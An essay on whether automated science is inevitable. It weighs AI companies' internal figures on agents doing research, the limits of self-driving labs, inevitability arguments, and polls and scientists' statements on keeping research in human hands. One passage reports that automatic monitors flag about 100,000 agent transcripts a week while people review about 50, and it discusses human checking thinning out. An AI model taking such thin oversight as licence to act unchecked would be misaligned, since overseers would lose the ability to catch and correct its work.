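# Is automated science inevitable? Competition, economic pressure and the possibility of refusing

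## What automated science is and how far it has come

Automated science is research in which machines choose questions, form hypotheses, design or run tests and draw conclusions. Scientists have long used machines to measure and calculate, but handing over the reasoning is newer. *The Automation of Science*, published by Ross King and colleagues in 2009, described a robot called Adam that formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast and tested them with its own laboratory equipment. Adam could work on only one kind of problem. The systems that matter now are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them as agents that receive a goal, write and run code, read the output and try again, for hours if necessary. Researchers can use the same agent to work on a proof, a data set or a faulty computer cluster.

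Some people think automated science is inevitable because companies and states compete for money and power and will build it to get ahead. Others answer that societies have held back technologies before and can do so again. It is hard to judge between these views without a clear idea of what automated science is and how much of it already exists.

### Weak and strong automation

In December 2025, Julian Togelius objected from the floor during a panel at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where the speakers were discussing how to replace people at every level of the scientific process. Togelius himself works on AI methods of the kind that automate research. The next day he wrote *Please, don't automate science!* (Togelius, 2025), which distinguishes "weak science automation", in which people keep important roles, from "strong science automation", in which they are redundant.

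Under weak automation, machines do much of the research, but the work still depends on people in some roles. Under strong automation, research proceeds at least as well without people. The test is whether the work would suffer if the people left, so a strongly automated lab may still employ people, such as a supervisor who approves everything without reading it.

An example from Anthropic is near the border between weak and strong automation. Its model Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it, as The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For this task, the automation is weak if the engineer sometimes spots a bad repair, and strong if she always says yes and would be right to. Someone watching for an afternoon might not be able to tell which it was.

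People can also end up checking very little of AI agents' work before anyone has shown that their checks are unnecessary. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). These figures give only a rough idea of how much people check, because the monitors look for dangerous behaviour and the count leaves out the ordinary supervision that engineers give their own agents.

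### The steps of research

Research consists roughly of choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running a test, interpreting the result, checking it and publishing it, though real projects repeat and skip steps. Machines have got much further with some of these steps than with others. The most detailed evidence comes from AI research, where the companies that build AI agents also record how their own staff use them.

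People still choose the large questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported in September 2026 that the company's staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, though this probably understates their part in it, since decisions take fewer words than programs. Machines do better on the smaller question of what to try next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

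Hypotheses, too, came mostly from people until recently. When OpenAI interviewed its researchers, they credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The Rundown AI reported that one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. Because these are recollections about a sample of ideas, they are better evidence that a change is happening than of how large it is.

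Automation has advanced furthest in building and running experiments, at least when the experiment is itself a computer program. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of work that OpenAI's agents produced. By August that category had grown, and the agents were also giving noticeably more technical help and monitoring more training runs. The number of experiments per researcher who ran any also rose, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, so the count does not show how much the agents contributed. Researchers also ask colleagues for help less often when an experiment breaks. Several teams held office hours for such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence concerns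 carrying out experiments more than devising them.

It is harder to establish how far AI has come in interpreting results. *AI as a scientific collaborator* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes Kevin Weil, who heads the company's science programme, as saying that researchers increasingly use its models to interpret complex data and get through rounds of experiments faster. OpenAI sells these models, and Weil gives no measurement to support his impression. In their interviews, OpenAI's own researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning output that looks like work but is not much use.

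Checking is easiest where a fixed rule decides what is correct. In mathematics, a program can verify a suitably written proof line by line, which is one reason AI has advanced so far in the field. Even so, when OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof checker, so when a machine produces more candidate results, someone has more checking to do.

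Drafting a paper for publication is no longer much of an obstacle for a language model. OpenAI released its October mathematics with formal versions of many of the proofs and summaries of the model's reasoning, so that outsiders could examine them. The company decided to release the work and was responsible for correcting the record.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that does clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company says, based on its own measurements, that it has met this goal. For comparison, The Next Web reports that Anthropic's best model in March 2024 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. OpenAI's second goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this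 system as working under human supervision, so the target, at least as worded, is still weak automation.

The company published more detailed figures on November 18, 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These averages cover very different kinds of work. According to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August 1 and October 18 the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

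The rise may partly reflect a change in what OpenAI's researchers delegate, as the company cautions, rather than better agents. People who learn which tasks an agent can do will hand over more of those, which raises the success rate even if the agent hasn't changed. The hours are also estimates. Success without help is a demanding standard that much useful work does not meet. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September post had involved at least one human intervention.

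Usage has grown regardless. By October the agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. In response to a hypothetical question in a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months.

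Anthropic has instead measured how people and machines divide the work. It uses a scale from 0 to 5 that the research group Epoch AI proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), along with a list of over sixty tasks that make up AI research. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5 it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

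By this measure Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家 reported that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none of it reached level 5. To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July and weighted them by human working time. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Because Claude was grading its own contribution, the 26% is best treated as a rough estimate. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because an agent can fail at half its tasks and still lead a large share of the work, or succeed at nearly all of them when it is given only small jobs.

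METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Readers of METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, also cannot check much of its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

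All this evidence indicates that AI research is not yet fully automated. According to a summary by the nonprofit Globaia, METR found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". Anthropic likewise writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached the point where an AI system designs and develops its own successor. AI research at the leading companies in late 2026 is therefore weak automation, though it is increasing every month.

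### Why laboratories are slower

An AI agent can run AI research experiments on a computer, but a chemistry experiment may need physical materials and equipment, such as powder and a furnace. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, no matter how well it is designed.

If the steps that machines can speed up take a fraction *p* of a project's time, then doing those steps instantly makes the whole project at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with one year spent on ideas, design and analysis and nine on laboratory work and trials. Doing the thinking instantly would cut the total to nine years, a speedup of about 1.1 times. Better thinking could save more time by avoiding trials that were going to fail. OpenAI expects a milder version of the same effect in its own work, where tasks that resist automation will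 take up more of its researchers' effort and the supply of computing power may limit how fast the work goes.

The obvious remedy is to automate the bench work too. A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that plans experiments, analyzes the results and selects the next experiment. A well-documented example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Its software generates a recipe by analogy with published ones. Robot arms mix and heat the ingredients, an X-ray instrument measures the product, and another program analyzes the measurement and generates a new recipe if the yield is poor. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous operation. It tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37%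 of them produced their target. Of the 17 compounds it failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow.

A more serious criticism came later, when Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The automatic analysis was unreliable. For instance, it tended to report a new, perfectly ordered crystal where atoms of different elements were probably sharing positions, which made the product a version of a known material. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as intended, but the software had misidentified the products. Newer models may well interpret X-ray patterns better than the 2023 software did, but furnaces heat powder no faster than they did then.

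### Who makes the choices

Whether research moves from weak towards strong automation, and in which fields, depends on decisions by several kinds of actor. AI companies decide what their agents should be able to do, and OpenAI has set a target date. States write the rules, fund much research and run their own laboratories; the US Department of Energy is already an OpenAI research partner. Universities decide whom to train and hire, and for what kind of work. Public and private funders can pay for people, computing power or robots. Journals decide what counts as a publishable result and how much checking it needs. Individual scientists choose which parts of their work to hand over to AI and how closely to read the output.

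## What it would mean for automated science to be inevitable

Some people think that none of these decisions will matter much. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) states this view most clearly. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning one technology or promoting another, but the barriers only delay the water. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now.

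Barnett and colleagues write about work in general and make no exception for research. They think a machine could in principle perform any task, and they look forward to a great age of invention once machines run the industries that support innovation. Their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, so they gain if readers believe the argument. This is a reason to check it closely, but not to reject it.

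### The argument in four premises

Weak automation has already reached AI research, so the dispute is now mostly about strong automation. Barnett and colleagues don't number their steps, but applied to research their inevitability argument has four premises:

- Arrival premise: once the prerequisites of a technology exist, someone soon invents it.
- Advantage premise: automating research gives those who do it a large economic or military gain.
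- Competition premise: actors who decline that gain have to follow the others or lose their place to them.
- Coordination premise: no rule, norm or agreement will be strong enough to hold all the relevant actors back.

The conclusion is that automated science will come, whatever people prefer.

Barnett and colleagues support the arrival premise with inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They illustrate the advantage premise with cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. On competition, they expect any nation that does without AI to fall far behind quickly, and companies that resist full automation to struggle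 or adapt. Their main evidence for the coordination premise is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them.

The argument needs all four premises. If the arrival premise is false, there may be nothing to adopt. If the advantage premise is false, the machines may go unused because they cost more than the scientists they would replace. If the gain is real but nobody has to match it, a university that keeps its human scientists might publish less than an automated rival and still carry on. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize from a self-described "technodeterminist", gives the Amish as an example of people who have held out against the incentives of the modern world. If the coordination premise is false, the pressure to follow whoever goes first may never arise, because a rule can stop anyone from going first.

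The words "whatever people prefer" add the condition that automated science would come even if most people, after thinking it over, would rather it didn't. If nearly everyone wants it, it will probably come, but that wouldn't show whether people could have refused it. In the inevitability argument, the competition premise is supposed to explain why an unwilling actor goes along, and the coordination premise why unwilling actors can't agree to hold back together. Preferences may still affect the advantage premise, because a government that values having trained scientists, and not only their results, gains less by replacing them.

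It is hard to establish a certain conclusion from four uncertain premises. Someone who is 90% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% confident that all four are true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656), which is far too low to call automated science inevitable based on this argument. Automated science might still arrive by another route, for example because people want it.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a similar gap between people who think AI is certain to transform society and people who think it is only likely to. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, belongs to the first group. In 1983 he said that technological progress would inevitably outpace human understanding, and that how this would happen was unimportant and couldn't yet be predicted. Ten years later he named competition as one of the mechanisms. He said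 the gains from superintelligent machines would be so large that people would do anything to build them first.

### What "inevitable" can mean

When people call automated science inevitable, they may be making any of these claims:

- Machines will some day be able to do research without people.
- They will be able to do it soon, and in roughly one form.
- Laboratories will use them so widely that research no longer needs people.
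- Nobody could have prevented this.

Barnett and colleagues defend some version of each, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. GPT-4 came two years after there was enough computing power to train it, which is some evidence of how quickly a capability can arrive but not of whether anyone has to use it.

Machines may be able to do a task long before they are cheap enough to be used for it. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, although mostly in limited settings, but they are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The same could happen in a chemistry laboratory. A machine might be able to take a project from question to conclusion by itself, while a machine and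 two chemists could do it for a tenth of the price. Research would then still need people, even though a machine could do it alone.

Machines may also be able to work alone before they can work as well alone as with people. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without human help. Removing the people at that point would still be catastrophic for output. Cotra sets a much higher bar for the full automation of AI research, which requires that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. A company just past that bar would still lose almost a quarter of its speed by firing them, so if it were in a race, competition would be a reason to keep them.

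In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility of AI that builds better AI, but likewise argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Automated science is inevitable if it would arrive whatever people did to prevent it. Suppose that by 2050 machines do all research, and that no government or company ever tried to prevent this. We still wouldn't know whether it had been inevitable, because we wouldn't know whether an attempt to prevent it would have succeeded.

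### Bostrom's completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the most careful version of the "some day" claim, the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom reasons that research on other things keeps making a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

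The condition is about development as a whole. A collapse of civilisation could end development, and so could a general decision to give up research. A ban on automated science alone would not, since people would go on improving computers, instruments and theories. If the conjecture is true, the capability would eventually come within reach despite such a ban.

But Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could fail. Some capability might be too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though other research continues. A permanent and effective ban on automated science would be an example of the second, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that a ban must fail is assuming what they need to prove.

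In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the conjecture as in a sense a denial of path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to shape which options are open later. He thinks path dependence does affect which technologies a society has in the short run. The conjecture implies that this effect eventually disappears, because every route leads to the same set of capabilities.

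An inevitable technology can still take a long time to arrive. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator called Difference Engine No. 2 in the late 1840s, and engineers finished building most of it in 1991. Sandberg notes that machinists in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough. A delay of about 140 years is consistent with the completion conjecture, but a similar delay in automating science would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to train as a scientist.

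The order in which technologies arrive matters too. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. *Water Above the Ocean* makes a similar point about the British Empire. Its breakup was probably inevitable, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

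Bostrom also says that people who obtain a capability need not use it in any particular way, or at all. The completion conjecture therefore supports the claim that machines will someday be able to do research on their own. It gives no date, and it doesn't imply that scientists will have nothing left to do.

### The older debate about technological determinism

Philosophers and historians have argued about such claims since the nineteenth century, usually under the name of technological determinism, a family of views on which technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. In an often-quoted line from 1847, Karl Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist.

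In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked whether technologies arrive in a fixed sequence and, separately, whether a given technology produces a given kind of society. The argument that automated science is inevitable depends mainly on the answer to the first question.

Heilbroner thought that technologies develop in a sequence. He pointed out that several people often invent the same thing at once, that progress rarely leaps ahead (nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from the atom), and that experts can often foresee roughly what will be possible in a few decades. He thought the sequence came from limits on what people know and what they can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood steam but struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder, and industrial steam technology had to wait for better metalworking. Heilbroner said that all this made his view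 plausible but did not prove it.

Heilbroner also limited the claim to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology". Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone used one to run a mill. So even if the sequence is fixed, a society may not take the next step. Barnett and colleagues need to show that societies will take it, and they argue that those that aren't interested will lose out to competitors. On his second question, Heilbroner recommended what William James had called "soft determinism", the view that machines strongly influence how people organise production but also reflect the society that designs them.

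The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further than Heilbroner. He thought that technique, his term for efficient methods of every kind as well as machines, had become a system that grows outside human control. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this fear at length in *Autonomous Technology* (1977).

Most historians of technology have taken the opposite, constructivist view that engineers, buyers, officials and users together decide what a technology will be, and could have decided otherwise. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994) reports that historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally see them as social products that democracies can control. *Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt 2026) goes further, saying that scholars of science and technology have "conclusively rejected" determinism.

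According to Tudge and Schmitt, however, the idea these scholars have rejected is that technology alone shapes society. Barnett and colleagues don't need that idea, because their premises about competition and coordination concern companies and states, which are themselves social. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a more relevant criticism, arguing that AI scenarios underestimate how much institutions, interests and shared meanings influence the direction a technology takes. But to defeat the inevitability argument, a critic would have to show that these influences can outweigh competition.

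In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a way to reconcile the two sides. He treated determinism as a family of claims that differ on how independently technology develops and how strongly it shapes society, and he argued that both sides can be right at different scales. Someone who studies one invention over ten years will find people making choices that could have gone another way, but most of those choices cancel out when whole societies are compared over centuries. Dafoe thought military and economic competition was the reason.

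The recent history of AI looks different at these two scales. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago points out that Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. A difference of a few decades is barely noticeable over five centuries. But people who say automated science is coming soon are talking about the next ten or twenty years, and at that scale the constructivists have the better case.

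### Whether any evidence could refute it

Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, also objects that Mechanize's thesis is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible evidence could count against it. He notes that the thesis narrows during the essay, from the claim that technologies in general "emerge almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right to the claim that nobody can stop those with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago suspects that Barnett and colleagues judge a technology's advantage by whether people ended up using it, so that any technology people did without counts as not having had a decisive advantage.

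Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draft animals, but he points out that people can push carts. A defender of Mechanize could answer that pushcarts didn't offer an overwhelming advantage. That may be true, but the answer is circular if the only evidence for it is that the Aztecs didn't use pushcarts.

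Narrowing a claim is legitimate, however, if the narrower version can be tested, and this one can. Barnett and colleagues explain their exceptions by saying that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. One could estimate whether a new technology has substitutes at a similar price, and how soon it would give an advantage, before anyone decides whether to adopt it.

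The substitutes test poses a problem for Mechanize's argument when it is applied to research. Barnett and colleagues accept that a technology is easy to restrain when an alternative works about as well and costs little more. The obvious substitute for strong automation is weak automation. Requiring a person to approve every experiment would delay a thousand projects running in parallel, but having a person decide once a month which diseases to work on would hardly slow them. If monthly direction is nearly as productive as having no people involved, then by Mechanize's own reasoning societies could choose it.

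Drago's objection is stronger about time. Barnett and colleagues allow that rules may delay a technology but set no limit on how long. They say that one generation without human cloning tells us relatively little, yet they count the collapse of American encryption controls within five years as evidence for their view. Without a time limit, they can treat any successful restraint as a delay while still counting failed restraint as support.

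He is less convincing when he says that people who really believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. A person can be sure somebody will build a railway and still want to be the one who builds it.

The different meanings of "inevitable" require different evidence. The claim that machines will someday be able to do research alone is the hardest to refute, because it has no deadline. Decades of heavy investment with no progress on some essential step, such as choosing good questions, would make it less likely. So far, the evidence from AI companies makes it more likely.

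The claim that this will happen soon can be proved wrong once someone attaches a date to it. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and, as Fisher and Severini recount, wrongly predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher is a useful date to watch, although meeting it might still mean only weak automation. The "one form" part of the claim would be doubtful if countries with similar resources automated research in lastingly different ways and got similar results.

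Testing the claim that research will stop needing people would mean waiting until machines can do research alone, then comparing laboratories that kept their scientists with laboratories that didn't. The claim would be false if the laboratories with scientists continued to make as many discoveries for the same money, or made fewer but kept their funding.

The claim that nobody can prevent automated science would be false if strong automation became feasible, independent estimates showed a large and quick advantage, and the main companies and states still went without it for fifty years. Mechanize could call that a delay, but most people alive at the start would never see it end. The arrival of strong automation would be good evidence for the claim only if people had seriously tried to stop it.

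People may not try to stop automated science if they believe that they can't. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia testified that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who took part in the hearings, likewise argued that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible. Fisher and Severini add that companies and states that believe a transformation is coming have a reason to race for it. If automated science arrived partly because legislators and companies thought it was bound to, it might not have arrived had they believed otherwise.

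## Whether people would prefer that science stay in human hands

Togelius heard a version of the genie argument after his protest at NeurIPS, where he told the speakers that their plan to replace people was evil. He said the room was full of young researchers who had come because they loved research, and the speakers wanted to take away something that gave their lives meaning. Afterwards, some people told him that automation was coming whether anyone wanted it or not, like a train that one can either board or stand in front of. Togelius found this "remarkably cowardly". He replied that the technology was more like a truck, and that society had better grab the steering wheel.

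One of the panellists asked Togelius whether he would rather have the joy of doing science than a cure for cancer and immortality. He answered that science was already making great progress with people in charge and would cure cancer eventually. Removing people might speed this up, but he didn't think a faster cure would be worth it if people could never do science again. Another panellist suggested that people could carry on with science as a hobby, as they still play chess even though computers are much better at it. Togelius loves games, but he doesn't consider playing them as meaningful as adding to human knowledge.

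Others thought there would always be work in science that only people could do, or that full automation was too far off to argue about. Togelius said he hoped they were right. Most of the people he talked to thanked him for voicing worries they already had, though people who seek out a speaker after a protest are not a representative sample of the audience.

It matters how many people agree with him, because the inevitability argument is about what would happen against people's wishes.

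### What people do and what they would want

A reflective preference is what someone would want after considering the facts and consequences, as opposed to what people's separate choices bring about. Suppose a chemist would rather that no laboratory let AI agents choose its experiments. She uses one anyway, because her competitors all do and she will lose her grant if she publishes half as much as they do. Nobody has offered her a choice about chemistry as a whole, so her decision shows only that she would rather use an agent than be the only chemist without one. Anyone who measured support by counting users would wrongly include her.

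Americans are using AI more while their opinion of it worsens. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, and that roughly one adult in four used chatbots daily. It also found that more adults expected AI to affect them badly than well. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the same pattern of rising use and worsening opinion. Rising use is therefore poor evidence of public approval. These totals don't prove that the same people use AI and wish it didn't exist, since the daily users could mostly be people who like it.

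Polls ask people directly what they want, but respondents usually answer within seconds, without looking anything up. Reflection could change their answers in either direction. Someone who dislikes the idea of automated science might change their mind when their daughter falls ill, while someone who favours it in the hope of faster cures might lose interest on learning how much of the delay comes from clinical trials.

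### Three preferences that are easy to confuse

Someone who wants science to stay in human hands may want people to keep a role in research, AI to develop more slowly, or strong automation never to happen. Togelius wants people to keep useful roles, opposes strong automation, and sees no need to speed up research on automating science. Other people hold only one of these views.

An engineer who fears losing control of AI may want a slower pace without caring whether people or machines do chemistry fifty years from now. A biologist may want research to go as fast as possible, as long as people still do it. Even under strong automation, a government could preserve researchers' jobs by continuing to pay them after machines had made them unnecessary. This would be the chess answer with government funding, and Togelius would presumably reject it because he wants people's contributions to be useful.

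Evidence for one preference can therefore be weak evidence for another. Most of the polling concerns pace.

### Pace

Pew Research Center surveyed US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, and found that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans answered "too quickly", while 1% of all respondents answered "too slowly".

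The figures were similar in October, when the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026). In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Three organisations found similar majorities over eight months, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one questionnaire.

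It is less clear what the majority has in mind. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night and was afraid for his job. He could want fewer of those trucks and still want more robots doing chemistry. About eight in ten adults in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But a laboratory with no scientists in it could still be under human control if its owners decided what it worked on and could shut it down.

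People may also answer differently when a slower pace has a drawback. In a poll Fox News reported in December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But losing ground to China is a different drawback from waiting longer for a cancer treatment, and Quinnipiac University found Americans divided about what AI will do to health care. A pollster who wanted to know about automated science would have to ask about the trade-off directly, for example whether society should let machines work alone if they could find treatments five years sooner that way than by working with scientists.

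The heads of two leading AI companies have also said that they would like more time. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" than he was predicting might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would take some coordination. Amodei expected AI to be better than people at everything in perhaps one to two years, and wished it would take five to ten. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Hassabis said "I think so" when asked in another session whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's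 *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

An executive risks little by saying this, and neither man offered to slow down his own company. Amodei also had a policy to promote. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would leave a contest between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could "work out" that contest. Still, if the competition premise is right, we would expect to hear executives say they want to slow down provided others do too.

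Neither executive asked for science to stay in human hands. Hassabis said society would clearly want AI to cure diseases and find new sources of energy. He worried about people's sense of purpose, but he was optimistic because people already do many things for reasons other than money, from extreme sports to art. His argument is close to the chess answer that Togelius rejected.

Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, also wrote to its president about the pace of AI development. Green (2026) announced the letter on September 16 in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. The mathematicians feared for humanity's survival, and a person can share that fear without objecting to AI proving theorems.

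### Human roles

Mathematicians have had to think about their roles sooner than most scientists because AI has advanced so far in their field. In June 2026 a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to a University of Edinburgh outline, the declaration warns that AI could put the foundations of science under severe pressure but also describes AI as a major opportunity.

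Then, in September, an OpenAI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. About a week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, 2026). One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

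The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because they regard solving a problem as a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Before AI, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also set problems largely to develop students' skills. The medallists fear that if machines mass-produce answers, mathematicians will no longer pass ideas on to one another in this way.

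They write that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine study in mathematics, and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control it. They don't ask for a ban. Their statement therefore supports keeping roles for humans, which weak automation could allow.

More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by September 16, according to the mathematician M. Levent Doğan, one of two critics in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). That is a lot for such a small profession, but the total doesn't show what share of readers agreed, because we can't count those who read the statement and disagreed. Tao himself regretted not having time to consult more widely.

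Even Fields medallists disagree. In his blog post *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a great deal from working on problems. But he thinks many mathematicians, including himself, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He didn't want to suggest that this temperament was wrong.

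People like Gowers may have more to lose from strong automation than those who mainly want to understand. People can still learn why a theorem is true from a machine's proof, but they can no longer be the first to prove it. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to work out how people prove theorems so that computers could do the same. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without anyone having worked this out, and he says that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared.

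### The case for wanting automation

Barnett and colleagues think full automation is desirable as well as inevitable. They expect it to bring medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now living, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They understand why people want to keep human labour relevant for as long as possible, but think the gains will probably far outweigh the drawbacks, and that society should therefore automate quickly.

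If a disease kills 500,000 people a year and strong automation would bring a complete cure four years sooner, keeping people in research would mean about two million more deaths from that disease alone. Togelius's assurance that science will eventually cure cancer doesn't help the people who die before it does. A patient may well think that her life matters more than a scientist's sense of purpose.

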